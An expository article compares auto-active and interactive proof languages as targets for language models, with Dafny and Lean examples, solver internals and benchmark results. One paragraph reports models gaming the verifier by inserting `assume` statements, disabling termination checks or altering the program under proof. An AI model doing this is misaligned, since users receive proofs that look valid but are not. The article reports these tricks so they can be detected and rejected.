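# Auto-active and interactive proof languages as targets for language models

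## How the two kinds of proof language work

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of its behavior, with a machine checking the proof. A proof covers every input the description allows, while a test shows what the program does on only one. Formal verification has long depended on specialists, who may spend years on one large system. Interest has grown since large language models became able to write some of the proofs.

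The proof languages in use fall into two families. In an auto-active language, such as Dafny, Verus or F*, the author adds annotations to a program, and an automatic solver searches for the rest of the proof. In an interactive language, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the author builds the proof step by step, and a small checking program accepts or rejects the result. The choice of language seems to matter a good deal for models. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf models on "vericoding", its name for generating both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models solved most of the benchmark's Dafny tasks and a minority of its Lean tasks.

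### Specifications and proof obligations

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do. For a function, it consists of a signature (the function's name, inputs and outputs) and conditions. A precondition must hold when a caller invokes the function, and a postcondition must hold when the function returns. The Dafny tutorial gives the example of a method that takes integers `x` and `y` and returns `x + y` as `more` and `x - y` as `less`, with the postcondition `less < x < more`. Dafny rejects the method because the postcondition fails when `y` is zero or negative. The same code verifies with the precondition `0 < y`, but each caller must then prove that the `y` it passes is positive.

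In Dafny, a caller can rely only on a method's postcondition. The same tutorial defines a method `Abs` that computes absolute values, with the postcondition that the result is at least zero. A caller that writes `v := Abs(3)` can prove `0 <= v` but not `v == 3`, even though the code returns 3, because Dafny does not use the body of `Abs` when it checks the caller. A method that always returned 0 would meet the same postcondition, so proving `v == 3` requires a stronger one. Leaving out the bodies of called methods lets the verifier check each method separately, which keeps the work manageable in a large program.

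The verifier derives proof obligations, also known as verification conditions, from the code and its specification. These are logical formulas, and if all of them are valid (true for all values of their variables), the program meets its specification. The two families differ in what the author has to write and in what happens to the obligations afterwards.

### An upper bound, in Dafny

Take a function that returns an upper bound of an integer array, a number at least as large as every element. In Dafny it can look like this:

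```dafny
method UpperBound(a: array<int>) returns (ub: int)
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= ub
{
  ub := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= ub
  {
    if a[i] > ub { ub := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It means that for every integer `k`, if `k` is an index of the array, then `a[k]` is at most `ub`. The arrow `==>` is implication, which is true whenever its left side is false, so the postcondition requires nothing of `a[k]` when `k` is not an index of the array.

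For an array of negative numbers, this method returns 0, which is an upper bound but not the maximum. Dafny accepts the method because it proves only what the specification states, which here is that the result is an upper bound. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same function in Verus with 32-bit integers. A function that ignored the array and always returned the largest 32-bit integer would also satisfy that version's postcondition.

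The two lines that begin with `invariant` are annotations, text that helps the verifier and does not run. A verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will repeat, so it cannot simply follow the code from start to finish. It relies instead on loop invariants, which are conditions that hold when execution reaches the loop and again after each pass through the body. The second invariant is the important one here. It requires `ub` to be at least as large as every element the loop has visited so far, and it gives rise to three obligations.

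1. The invariant holds on entry. At that point `i` is 0, no integer `j` satisfies `0 <= j < 0`, and the statement about all such `j` is true because there are none (logicians speak of vacuous truth).
2. Each iteration preserves the invariant. If it holds at the start of a pass through the loop body, it holds at the end of that pass, with the new values of `i` and `ub`.
3. The invariant implies the postcondition on exit. The loop stops only when `i < a.Length` is false, so every index of the array is then below `i`, and the invariant covers it.

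Without the first invariant, `0 <= i <= a.Length`, Dafny would report that `a[j]` in the second invariant might read past the end of the array. Dafny also generates obligations that the programmer did not write, namely that every array access stays in range and that the loop terminates. To prove termination, it needs a quantity that shrinks on each pass and has a lower bound. In a loop like this one, it infers `a.Length - i` automatically.

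The author has therefore written a program, a postcondition and two invariants, but no proof steps. Finding the invariant takes the most thought, because it must be strong enough to yield the postcondition and the loop must preserve it. In the Dafny tutorial's example of a loop that counts `i` up to `n`, the natural first attempt, `0 <= i < n`, fails because the last pass makes `i` equal to `n`.

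### What the solver does with an obligation

The obligations go to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. Z3 and cvc5 are the most common in this field. Dafny and several related tools first translate the annotated program into Boogie, a simpler language made for verification. The Boogie verifier then generates the conditions and submits them to Z3, as *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes.

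An SMT solver takes a set of formulas and searches for values that make all of them true at once. To prove that a proof obligation holds, a verifier gives the solver everything the program may assume, along with the negation of the obligation. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the obligation holds.

For the second obligation, preservation, the set comes to four formulas once the surrounding detail is gone. Write `ub'` for the value of `ub` after the loop body:

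```
(A)  0 ≤ i < length(a)
(B)  for all j:  0 ≤ j < i  →  a[j] ≤ ub         pattern: a[j]
(C)  ub' = a[i] if a[i] > ub, otherwise ub
(D)  not (for all j:  0 ≤ j < i + 1  →  a[j] ≤ ub')
```

(A) holds because the loop is still running. (B) is the invariant at the start of the pass, (C) describes the loop body, and (D) is the negated goal, the claim that the invariant fails for `i + 1`. The actual Verus query for this step is about 6,000 lines long, according to Shah and colleagues, because it includes a long prelude of axioms about vectors and other standard types.

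The refutation starts from (D). If a statement about all `j` is false, some particular index makes it false. The solver names that index `j0` (a step called skolemization), which gives `0 ≤ j0 < i + 1` and `a[j0] > ub'`. The term `a[j0]` matches the pattern `a[j]` attached to the invariant (B), so the solver adds the instance of (B) for `j = j0`: if `0 ≤ j0 < i`, then `a[j0] ≤ ub`.

The solver then splits the proof into two cases. If `j0 < i`, the instance gives `a[j0] ≤ ub`, and (C) gives `ub ≤ ub'`, so `a[j0] ≤ ub'`, which contradicts the choice of `j0`. If `j0 ≥ i`, then `j0 = i`, because no integer lies strictly between `i` and `i + 1`, and therefore `a[j0] = a[i]`. But (C) also gives `a[i] ≤ ub'`, which is again a contradiction. Since both cases fail, the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

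Different parts of the solver handle these steps. The central part is a SAT solver, a search procedure for pure true-or-false logic, which proposes a truth value for every elementary statement, such as `j0 < i`. Separate modules for equality and arithmetic check each proposed assignment. If an assignment contradicts the rules of equality or arithmetic, the module rejects it and adds a clause that rules out the same mistake. The search ends when an assignment passes every module or when none is left. The equality module infers `a[j0] = a[i]` from `j0 = i`, and the arithmetic module uses the fact that no integer lies between `i` and `i + 1`.

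### Patterns decide which facts the solver uses

Most of the trouble in solver-backed verification comes from steps like the second one in that refutation, where the solver had to choose an instance of formula (B). The formula is about all integers `j`, so it has infinitely many instances, and the solver needed exactly one. It found that instance through the pattern, also called a trigger. Under the commonly agreed meaning, given in *Reasoning with Triggers* (Dross, Conchon and colleagues, 2012), the solver may assume the formula for a term `t` only when the pattern, with `t` filled in, matches something already known. The paper adds that this rule is vague because it doesn't specify when a term becomes known.

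A true and easy assertion can fail because nothing in it matches the pattern for the assumption needed to prove it. *Forall and triggers*, a chapter of the Verus guide, gives an example with a sequence `s` of at least five numbers and the assumption that `is_even(s[i])` holds for every valid index `i`, with `is_even(s[i])` as the pattern. The assertion `is_even(s[3])` succeeds. The assertion `s[3] % 2 == 0` means the same thing but fails, because it doesn't contain `is_even` and so doesn't prompt the solver to use the assumption. Both succeed if the proof asserts `is_even(s[3])` first, which adds no new mathematics but gives the solver a term that matches the pattern.

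A looser pattern, `s[i]`, would have matched at once. It would also have matched every other mention of an element of `s`, and the resulting instances could have slowed the solver down with unnecessary facts. The Verus guide says that no single choice of pattern is best.

Claims of existence depend on patterns slightly differently. To prove that some index has a property, the solver needs a witness, and it takes its candidates from the terms that match, as Verus' *Proofs about forall and exists* explains. In the guide's chapter on binary search, Verus' *Example*, the search function requires the number sought to be in the vector. Before searching for 30 in a vector it has just filled with 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, a caller must assert that element 3 equals 30, or the solver has no candidate to try.

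That chapter also shows how much the wording of a specification can matter. A definition of "sorted" can compare any two positions, `v[i] <= v[j]` whenever `i <= j`, or only neighbours, `v[i] <= v[i + 1]`. Both definitions describe the same vectors. The solver proves the binary search's loop invariant unaided with the first, but with the second, the pattern `v[i]` causes a matching loop, an endless chain of instantiations. The guide recommends changing the definition rather than adding many assertions by hand.

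The languages differ in who picks the patterns. Dafny's FAQ advises users against writing patterns themselves and suggests rephrasing the quantified statement instead. Verus chooses patterns automatically if the user gives none, and prints a note when confidence in the choice is low. F* relies on patterns the most. *Quantifiers and patterns*, a page on the project's wiki, explains that F* uses only patterns and switches off the solver's more elaborate instantiation methods because they are too unpredictable.

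Some annotations in these languages add content to the proof, as the loop invariant does, while others only steer the solver towards a fact that already follows from what it has been given. Proofs by induction need annotations with content, because SMT solvers usually cannot do induction automatically. The standard workaround, described in the overview of the Verus guide, is to write a recursive function whose postcondition is the statement to prove. The recursive call then supplies the induction hypothesis.

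### The same function in Lean

Lean has no need to disguise an induction as a function call. A functional version of the upper bound works on a list, which is either empty (`[]`) or an element `x` followed by a shorter list `xs` (`x :: xs`):

```lean
def upperBound : List Int → Int
  | []      => 0
  | x :: xs => max x (upperBound xs)

theorem le_upperBound (l : List Int) (y : Int) (h : y ∈ l) :
    y ≤ upperBound l := by
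  induction l with
  | nil => cases h
  | cons x xs ih =>
    simp only [upperBound]
    rw [List.mem_cons] at h
    cases h with
    | inl hx => omega
    | inr ht =>
      have hb := ih ht
      omega
```

The layout differs from Dafny's. The program comes first and contains no proof. The specification is a separate theorem that, for any list `l`, every integer `y` in `l` is at most `upperBound l`. Bursuc and colleagues describe this as a general difference between the families. In an interactive language, a definition contains the signature and implementation, and a theorem contains the conditions and their proof. In Dafny and Verus, the signature and conditions appear together, and the proof is interleaved with the code.

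Everything after `by` is the proof. It consists of tactics, commands that transform the current goal into simpler goals or close it. A proof by induction on a list shows that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for `xs`, it also holds for `x :: xs`. This covers every list, since every list can be built from the empty one by adding elements at the front. In the empty case, the hypothesis `h` would mean that `y` is a member of a list with no members. `cases h` checks the ways this could be true, finds none, and closes the goal.

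In the other part, `simp only [upperBound]` replaces the function by its definition, and the `rw` line rewrites "`y` is in `x :: xs`" as "`y` equals `x`, or `y` is in `xs`". At this point Lean displays the following:

```
case cons
y x : Int
xs : List Int
ih : y ∈ xs → y ≤ upperBound xs
h : y = x ∨ y ∈ xs
⊢ y ≤ max x (upperBound xs)
```

This is a proof state, the goals still to prove together with the facts available for each. Above the symbol `⊢` stands the context, with the induction hypothesis `ih` among the facts, and after it stands the conclusion to reach. The next tactic, `cases h`, splits the "or". Lean replaces the one goal with two:

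```
case cons.inl
y x : Int
xs : List Int
ih : y ∈ xs → y ≤ upperBound xs
hx : y = x
⊢ y ≤ max x (upperBound xs)

case cons.inr
y x : Int
xs : List Int
ih : y ∈ xs → y ≤ upperBound xs
ht : y ∈ xs
⊢ y ≤ max x (upperBound xs)
```

The labels after `case` name the goals. Tactics usually take these names from the constructors or fields involved, according to *Reading Proof States*, a section of Lean's reference manual. In the first goal, `y` equals `x`, so `y` cannot exceed the larger of `x` and another number. The tactic `omega`, which decides linear arithmetic over the integers, closes this goal. In the second goal, `have hb := ih ht` applies the induction hypothesis and adds the fact `y ≤ upperBound xs` to the context, and `omega` then closes the goal.

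This proof is mathematically close to the Dafny proof. The induction hypothesis plays the role of the loop invariant, and the split between `y = x` and `y ∈ xs` corresponds to the solver's split between `j0 = i` and `j0 < i`. But here the author chose the instance and made the split, which the solver did in Dafny. The distinction is not sharp, since `omega` is itself a small automatic prover, and a Lean author who knows the library's automation well could shorten this proof. Still, a Lean author must know which step comes next and sees a proof state after each one.

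Each tactic in Lean contributes to a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel, a deliberately small program, checks the whole term and decides whether the proof is valid. According to the Lean reference manual, a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, not a false theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says the system is designed this way so that users can have a rich and extensible system on top of the kernel and still export the finished proof for verification by an independent checker.

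### What the user has to trust

Relying on a Dafny, Verus or F* proof requires trusting the SMT solver and the translation of the program into formulas, whereas relying on a Lean or Rocq proof requires trusting the kernel.

The difference in size is large. Shah and colleagues count 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in cvc5. They cite earlier work that found bugs in such solvers, and observe that program verifiers do not check the proofs that solvers can produce. To narrow the gap, they built Sundance, a solver of about 13,600 lines that produces a checkable proof whenever it answers "unsatisfiable". On Verus queries held out during development, it solved 90.2% within a minute, against 99.8% for Z3 with proof output switched off. They note that this comparison favours Z3, because every query came from a project whose developers had already verified it with Z3. Even when a solver's proof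 is checked, users must still trust the translation from program to formulas.

A kernel does not check everything either. According to the Lean manual, even after a separate program has run a finished proof through the kernel again, the formal statement must still mean what its readers think it means, and the people who wrote the imported libraries must not have intended to deceive. The first condition applies equally to Dafny, as the method that returns 0 for an array of negative numbers showed.

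### Six languages

Leino and Moskal introduced the term "auto-active", a blend of "automatic" and "interactive", in a 2010 workshop paper, *Usable Auto-Active Verification*, though some of the tools it describes are older. Furia, Nordio and colleagues, who built a verifier of this kind for the language Eiffel, place auto-active tools between two older classes in *AutoProof* (2016). Fully automatic tools need only the program but tend to check a fixed set of properties, such as the absence of invalid pointers. Interactive tools can prove arbitrarily complex properties, with an expert guiding the prover whenever it gets stuck. An auto-active tool runs without interruption until it succeeds or fails, and the user guides it beforehand through annotations. Furia and colleagues acknowledge that this classification is fuzzy.

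Dafny is the purest example of the auto-active style. Leino designed it after working on Spec#, a verifier for a dialect of C#, where the complexity of a real object-oriented language had made verification harder. Dafny leaves out most of that complexity. It looks like an ordinary imperative language, with methods, loops and arrays, but it also has functions whose body is a single expression. The verifier uses the bodies of functions but not those of methods, so a specification can mention a function directly. For example, `abs(3) == 3` verifies immediately if `abs` is a function.

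Verus applies the same approach to Rust, an existing systems language. Programmers write specifications and proofs inside Rust source files, in a syntax close to Rust's, and mark each function as specification, proof or executable code. Rust's type system already controls which parts of a program may change which memory, so Verus has less to prove about memory changes with the solver. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Microsoft and Amazon use Verus in production.

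F* is a functional language in which a function's type includes its preconditions and postconditions. Like Dafny and Verus, it sends its proof obligations to Z3. It also has tactics, which an author can use on obligations that Z3 handles badly, so it mixes the auto-active and interactive styles. Cryptographic code is among its best-known uses.

Lean is both a programming language and an interactive prover, and users write new tactics in Lean itself, according to the introduction to the Lean manual. Much of its appeal comes from Mathlib, a community library of formal mathematics that, by Tan's account, contains hundreds of thousands of theorems. Lean is also used for software. Amazon Web Services wrote a Lean specification of Cedar, its authorization language, and tests the production Rust code against that specification.

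Rocq, formerly called Coq, is a prover that French researchers began developing in the 1980s. Its logic is closely related to Lean's. As in Lean, the author writes definitions in a functional language and proofs in tactics, and a kernel checks the resulting terms. Its most famous use in software is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning.

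Isabelle also dates from the 1980s, and most people use it with higher-order logic, a simpler foundation than the type theories of Lean and Rocq. Users often write proofs in a structured style that states the intermediate facts in order, somewhat as a textbook would. Isabelle is interactive, but it also uses the kind of automation that auto-active languages rely on. Its Sledgehammer tool passes a goal to external automatic provers, including SMT solvers, and then tries to rebuild any proof they find as one that Isabelle's own kernel accepts.

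## How much of the proof the model has to write

To verify the upper-bound function in Dafny, the author wrote two invariants and left the rest of the proof to Z3. In Lean, the author wrote the induction, the rewriting and the split into cases. According to Tan, a language model working in Dafny likewise mostly writes hints, which are short annotations that give the solver the right intermediate facts, while a model working in Lean has to search through tactics, select lemmas and manage the local context.

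A model that writes less has fewer chances to make a mistake. This makes auto-active languages easier for models only if the hints are short, the solver can do whatever the model leaves out, and a short set of hints is easier to get right than a longer list of steps.

### Annotations in Dafny and Verus

*AxDafny* (2026) separates program synthesis, which produces the code that runs, from proof synthesis, which produces the annotations. There are fairly few kinds of annotation. The examples below use Dafny's syntax, and Verus has counterparts for most of them.

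| Annotation | What it gives the verifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loop invariant | A fact that holds before and after every pass through a loop | `invariant r*r <= N` |
| Termination measure | A quantity that shrinks on each pass or recursive call | `decreases high - low` |
| Assertion | An intermediate fact to prove first and use afterwards | `assert a[3] == 30;` |
| Calculation | A chain of equalities or inequalities, with each link proved separately | `calc { ... }` |
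| Lemma and lemma call | A statement with its own proof, and the values to apply it to | `sos_identity(a, b, c);` |
| Trigger | The pattern that decides when the solver uses a "for all" fact | `{:trigger a[j]}` |
| Ghost code | Variables and functions that exist only for the proof | `ghost var visited := {};` |
| Context control | A limit on what the solver sees at one time | `{:isolate_assertions}` |

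Sometimes a single line of proof is enough. A post on the Dafny blog gives the example of a method that finds the integer square root of `N` by counting `r` up from 0 while `(r+1)*(r+1) <= N`. The postcondition is `r*r <= N < (r+1)*(r+1)`. The right half is true when the loop stops, because the loop condition is then false. The left half needs the invariant `r*r <= N`, and with that line added, Z3 proves the whole method.

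The post introduces dafny-annotator, a tool that leaves the model even less of the work. The model only has to propose an annotation, and a search program tries it in every position the syntax allows. To test the tool, its developers stripped all the annotations from 326 programs collected from GitHub. Only 83 then failed to verify. Dafny proved the other 243 without annotations, even where the original programmers had written them.

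### Steps in Lean and Rocq

Interactive proofs also draw on a few basic kinds of step. The Lean proof of the upper bound used most of them, and Rocq has close counterparts:

- Induction (`induction` in both languages).
- Case analysis (`cases` in Lean, `destruct` in Rocq).
- Rewriting (`rw` in Lean, `rewrite` in Rocq).
- Lemma application uses a known theorem, through tactics such as `exact` and `apply`. The author has to find the theorem in a library and give its exact name.
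- Automated tactics finish goals of a particular kind, such as linear arithmetic (`omega` in Lean, `lia` in Rocq) or algebraic identities (`ring` in both).

The first problem of the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad shows how much the two kinds of proof can differ. It asks for a proof that 21*n* + 4 and 14*n* + 3 have no common factor greater than 1 for any positive integer *n*. *miniF2F-Dafny* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) prints a Lean proof written by Seed-Prover, a specialised AI prover, beside a Dafny proof that consists only of an empty pair of braces, `{}`.

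The Lean proof writes out the steps of Euclid's algorithm. It uses `ring` to confirm that 21*n* + 4 equals (7*n* + 1) + (14*n* + 3), selects the left argument of the greatest common divisor, and rewrites it as that sum. The library lemma `Nat.gcd_add_mul_left_left` then removes the 14*n* + 3 term, which leaves the greatest common divisor of 7*n* + 1 and 14*n* + 3. The proof swaps the two numbers, confirms that 14*n* + 3 equals 1 + 2(7*n* + 1), and uses the lemma again. This leaves the greatest common divisor of 1 and 7*n* + 1, which another lemma reduces to 1.

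Seed-Prover had to name three library lemmas and choose where to apply each rewrite. A skilled Lean user could probably write a shorter proof. The Dafny proof isn't fully automatic either, because it depends on axioms about greatest common divisors that the benchmark's creators supplied.

### How much the solver proves without hints

That problem is one of 488 in the benchmark, half for testing and half for validation. Bakšys and colleagues translated them from miniF2F, a standard collection of formal mathematics problems that had previously existed only for interactive provers and similar systems. The 244 test problems include 45 from the AMC and 15 from the AIME, two American school competitions, and 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rest come from high-school and undergraduate courses. Each problem is a Dafny lemma with an empty body, which the model has to fill in if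 the empty proof fails.

The latest version of the paper, from the 2026 ICML conference, gives these results for the test problems:

| Method | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's `grind` tactic alone | 79 | 32.4% |
| Dafny with an empty proof | 95 | 38.9% |
| Dafny with hints from GPT-OSS 20B | 106 | 43.4% |
| Dafny with hints from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 136 | 55.7% |
| Dafny with hints from Claude Opus 4.6 | 153 | 62.7% |

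Each model had up to four independent attempts at a problem, and in each attempt it could correct its proof up to three times after seeing Dafny's errors. The models' figures include the 95 problems that Dafny proves without hints. Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, therefore proved 58 of the remaining 149 problems, or 39%, well below its headline figure of 62.7%. GPT-OSS 20B proved only 11 of them.

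The comparison with `grind`, a general-purpose automated tactic, also makes the two families look less different. Dafny with an empty proof solved 16 more problems than Lean with the single word `grind`. Both solved 67 problems, Dafny alone solved 28, and `grind` alone solved 12. Dafny's extra successes were mostly in algebra and number theory coursework. A Lean author can also try other automated tactics when `grind` fails, so 32.4% is a lower limit on what Lean can prove without a written argument.

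Most of Dafny's score seems to come from the solver, not from the axioms in the benchmark's supporting files. Those files define 81 mathematical functions and other objects and contain 174 lemmas, of which 160 were originally axioms. Bakšys and colleagues have since proved 128 of the 160. When they removed the definitions file and tried the empty proofs again, 142 of the 201 test and validation problems that Dafny had solved without hints still verified. The other 59 use functions that the file defines, such as powers, square roots and greatest common divisors.

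Models don't necessarily prove more mathematics in Dafny than in Lean. Bakšys and colleagues cite a Lean system, Hilbert, that solves 99.2% of miniF2F. Leading Lean systems use specialised models or elaborate search with large computing budgets, while the Dafny experiment used general-purpose models and a modest budget, so we can't tell from the two scores which language is easier. But Hilbert's score does show that a model can succeed when it has to write more of the proof.

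### Annotating 110 programs

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) report a much higher success rate for ordinary programs. They assembled 110 Dafny programs, such as binary search, insertion sort and a test for prime numbers. Most came from existing collections, and ten were new. They kept the code, the comments describing its purpose and the tests, but removed every annotation. The model had to write both the specification (preconditions and postconditions) and the proof (invariants, lemmas and assertions).

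The best setup ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 side by side and kept the better answer from each round. After a failure, it gave both models Dafny's error messages and had them try again. This solved 47.3% of the programs on the first attempt, 94.5% within five attempts and 98.2% (108 programs) within eight. Opus 4.5 alone reached 96.4% within ten attempts. Without the error messages, five fresh attempts by the pair solved only 57.3%.

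An answer counted as correct if Dafny 4.11.0 verified it within one minute. The programs include test methods whose assertions Dafny checks without running anything. A test can rely only on the specification of the method it calls, so verification fails if the postcondition is too weak to prove the test's assertions. Faria and colleagues also compared the generated specifications with ones written by experts and found 106 of the 110 logically equivalent. Of the other four, three had a precondition that was too weak and one had a postcondition that was too strong.

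A model can also cheat the verifier by inserting an `assume` statement, which Dafny accepts without proof, or by switching off the termination check. Faria and colleagues tell the model in their prompts not to use such tricks, but they still recommend that a person inspect the results. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes models that changed the program when they couldn't find the right annotations. The DafnyPro system uses Dafny's parser to reject any answer that changes the program.

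The expert versions in this study contain 2,505 lines of code and 1,211 lines of annotation, a moderate ratio of about half a line of annotation per line of code. By comparison, according to the Dafny blog post, CompCert's Rocq proofs are eight times the size of the compiler. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the language, since a compiler is far harder to verify than a binary search. Still, for small programs, a model working in Dafny seems to have little proof to write.

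### Large proofs are long in Dafny too

Harder programs need long annotations. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to verify 37 complex algorithms, mostly on graphs. Their files contain over 2,300 lemmas and more than 74,000 lines of Dafny, counting the programs and their specifications. The A* search algorithm took 288 lines and 7 lemmas. The Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices, took 9,731 lines and 370 lemmas.

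Something similar happens in mathematics once the solver gets stuck. One Olympiad problem from 1964 asks for a proof that, for the sides *a*, *b* and *c* of a triangle,

*a*²(*b* + *c* − *a*) + *b*²(*c* + *a* − *b*) + *c*²(*a* + *b* − *c*) ≤ 3*abc*.

In the miniF2F-Dafny experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 found that twice the difference between the right and left sides equals

(*a* − *b*)²(*a* + *b* − *c*) + (*b* − *c*)²(*b* + *c* − *a*) + (*c* − *a*)²(*c* + *a* − *b*).

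No term in this sum is negative, because any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third. The model then expanded each product line by line in `calc` statements. Such a proof is hardly a hint, because the model has supplied the idea and most of the steps, much as it would in Lean, and the solver checks the individual lines.

Proof length doesn't appear to be much of an obstacle for recent models. Wesselink and colleagues report that Claude verified Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which finds the largest possible set of pairs in a graph, while a person only chose the problem and monitored progress. The result has 3,285 lines and 82 lemmas. Claude had a detailed Isabelle proof of the algorithm to learn from, though, and a store of techniques from earlier work.

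### Hints for a search the model cannot see

Every step in a Lean proof has a definite effect on the goal, whereas the effect of a Dafny hint depends on the solver, Z3. The hint may state a fact Z3 can already derive, the proof may need a different fact, or the extra fact may slow Z3 down. Bakšys and colleagues say a key limitation of current models is that they are poor at judging what Z3 can prove by itself.

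One of their examples asks for a proof that *pq* − (*p* + *q*) is never 194 when *p* and *q* are primes between 4 and 18. A mathematician might observe that equality would require (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 195, which is impossible because the left side is even and 195 is odd. Qwen 3 Coder 30B wrote six assertions: 195 is odd, and 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16 are even. Those five even numbers are the possible values of *p* − 1, but the proof never mentions *p* − 1 or the factorisation. Dafny accepted the proof. Z3 could do the arithmetic in these assertions unaided, so it is hard to tell from the text why they help.

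In the more systematic 110-program study, Faria and colleagues found that 56% of the programs needed "proof helpers", which are assertions or lemmas that the verifier needs in addition to the specification and loop invariants. For example, a test that 10 is not prime may fail until someone adds `assert 10 % 2 == 0`, which gives the solver a divisor. It was difficult to predict which programs would need helpers.

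Across 1,540 pairings of a program with a model setup, the researchers estimated how features of the expert solution affected a model's odds of success. With other features held constant, each extra line of code lowered the odds by about 7%, each extra line of annotation by about 5%, and each extra proof helper by about 44%. These effects aren't directly comparable, because one helper may be a lemma of many lines, but they are still strong evidence against measuring difficulty by the amount of text. The two programs that the combined models never solved, fast modular exponentiation and prime factorisation, needed 4 and 10 lemmas in the expert versions.

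Models also write hints that the proof doesn't need. The successful programs in the study were 63.2% longer than the expert versions, mainly because the models kept adding assertions as they tried to repair failures. Automatically deleting whatever Dafny didn't need reduced the excess to 10.6%.

In a large program, surplus facts can prevent the solver from completing a proof. Wesselink and colleagues found that the main difficulty was often organising the proof for the solver, even when the necessary mathematics was already there. Their verification of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyses the paths through a program's control flow, still had 36 timeouts after they hid some definitions from the solver. Claude and its supervisors then hid all the definitions in the main method and used lemmas to reveal only the facts that each step required. The model had to write more as a result,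 but the timeouts disappeared and the solver's resource use fell by 93%.

### Steps that the model can check separately

Explicit steps partly make up for their number by letting a model work on a proof in pieces. Lean checks tactics in order, so the model can keep the ones that worked and replace the one that failed. The model can also state an intermediate fact, prove it separately and return to the main goal.

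Dafny allows some of this, since it checks each assertion and reports the ones it cannot prove. But a true assertion may not help verify the method, and the dafny-annotator tool accepts any proposed annotation that Dafny can prove, even one that doesn't help. A Lean tactic can also lead to a dead end, for example by replacing a provable goal with an unprovable one, though the model can at least read the remaining goal.

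A model writing interactive proofs must know the library. If it misremembers the name of a lemma, the step fails even when the mathematics is right. A model writing Dafny doesn't need this knowledge as long as the solver can find the argument, but it does once it starts to rely on a library of lemmas, as Wesselink and colleagues' models did.

### The extra burden in Verus

Verus divides the proof work as Dafny does, but the model has to write more of it. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so a loop that adds up an array can use `s := s + a[i]` without further proof. Ordinary Rust code uses fixed-width integers, so for the same loop in Verus the model must also prove that the sum never exceeds the largest value the type can hold, usually by adding a precondition and an invariant.

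Before the proof can succeed, the model's code must also satisfy Rust's ownership rules, which give each value a single owner and restrict how other parts of the program may use it. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models kept making syntax and type errors in Verus through 15 rounds of repair, whereas in Dafny they soon got past such errors and could work on the proof.

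## Solver timeouts and proof states as signals of failure

Models rarely get a long proof right at the first attempt, so they need useful feedback from the checker when a proof fails. Dafny and Verus may report which condition the solver couldn't prove, or only that the solver ran out of time. Lean and Rocq show the goal that remains after a failed tactic. Fang and Xiong (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* that this difference makes interactive provers a promising choice for AI agents.

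### Why a solver may give no answer

No solver can settle every proof obligation. Dafny's specifications can combine "for all" and "there exists" freely, as in first-order logic, and no procedure can decide the validity of every first-order formula. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid formula, but it may run forever on an invalid one. Once the formulas also involve integer arithmetic, no search is guaranteed to find a proof of every valid formula.

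In practice, the trouble often comes from matching loops, in which instances of a "for all" statement keep producing terms that match its pattern again. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, give a small example, here with `f` as a function from integers to integers:

```
(1)  for all x:  f(x + 1) > f(x)        pattern: f(x)
(2)  f(0) > 0
(3)  f(3) < 0
```

Suppose that (1) and (2) are assumptions and (3) is the negated goal, so that the claim to prove is `f(3) ≥ 0`. The solver can proceed as follows:

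1. The term `f(0)` in (2) matches the pattern with `x = 0`, so the solver adds `f(1) > f(0)`.
2. The new term `f(1)` matches with `x = 1`, so the solver adds `f(2) > f(1)`.
3. The new term `f(2)` matches with `x = 2`, so the solver adds `f(3) > f(2)`.

Now `f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0`, which contradicts (3) and proves the claim. But the pattern would have allowed the process to continue. The term `f(3)` also matches, which gives `f(4) > f(3)`, then `f(5) > f(4)`, and so on.

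If the claim were `f(3) ≥ 10`, the solver would never reach a contradiction and could add instances forever. The claim doesn't follow from the assumptions, because `f(x) = x + 1` satisfies both and gives `f(3) = 4`.

Verifiers usually guard against this by limiting depth. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and a term that first appears in an instance is one level deeper than the term that matched the pattern. A limit of 3 is enough to prove `f(3) ≥ 0`. For `f(3) ≥ 10`, the solver stops at the limit and returns "unknown".

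The limit also prevents the solver from proving some true claims. `f(100) ≥ 0` follows from the same assumptions, but the chain from `f(0)` needs 100 instances, so with a limit of 3 the solver again returns "unknown". A higher limit would help here but can cause a timeout in a query with other assumptions. Cebeci and colleagues add a second assumption, `f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x)`, with the same pattern. Each instance contains two new terms that match, so a depth limit of *c* allows 2^(*c*−1) instances. At a limit of 100, the solver would time out unless it happened to find the contradiction early.

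*A Formal Model to Prove Instantiation Termination for E-matching-Based Axiomatisations (Extended Version)* (2024) notes that a matching loop may prevent the solver from finishing on some runs but not others, which makes these loops harder to debug.

Nonlinear arithmetic also causes solver failures. Solvers are good at linear arithmetic, which covers sums, comparisons and multiplication by constants. Nonlinear arithmetic includes products of two variables and, in Dafny, usually division and remainders. According to Dafny's guide to optimizing verification, proving arbitrary nonlinear facts is undecidable, so the solver relies on incomplete heuristics and often fails to find a proof.

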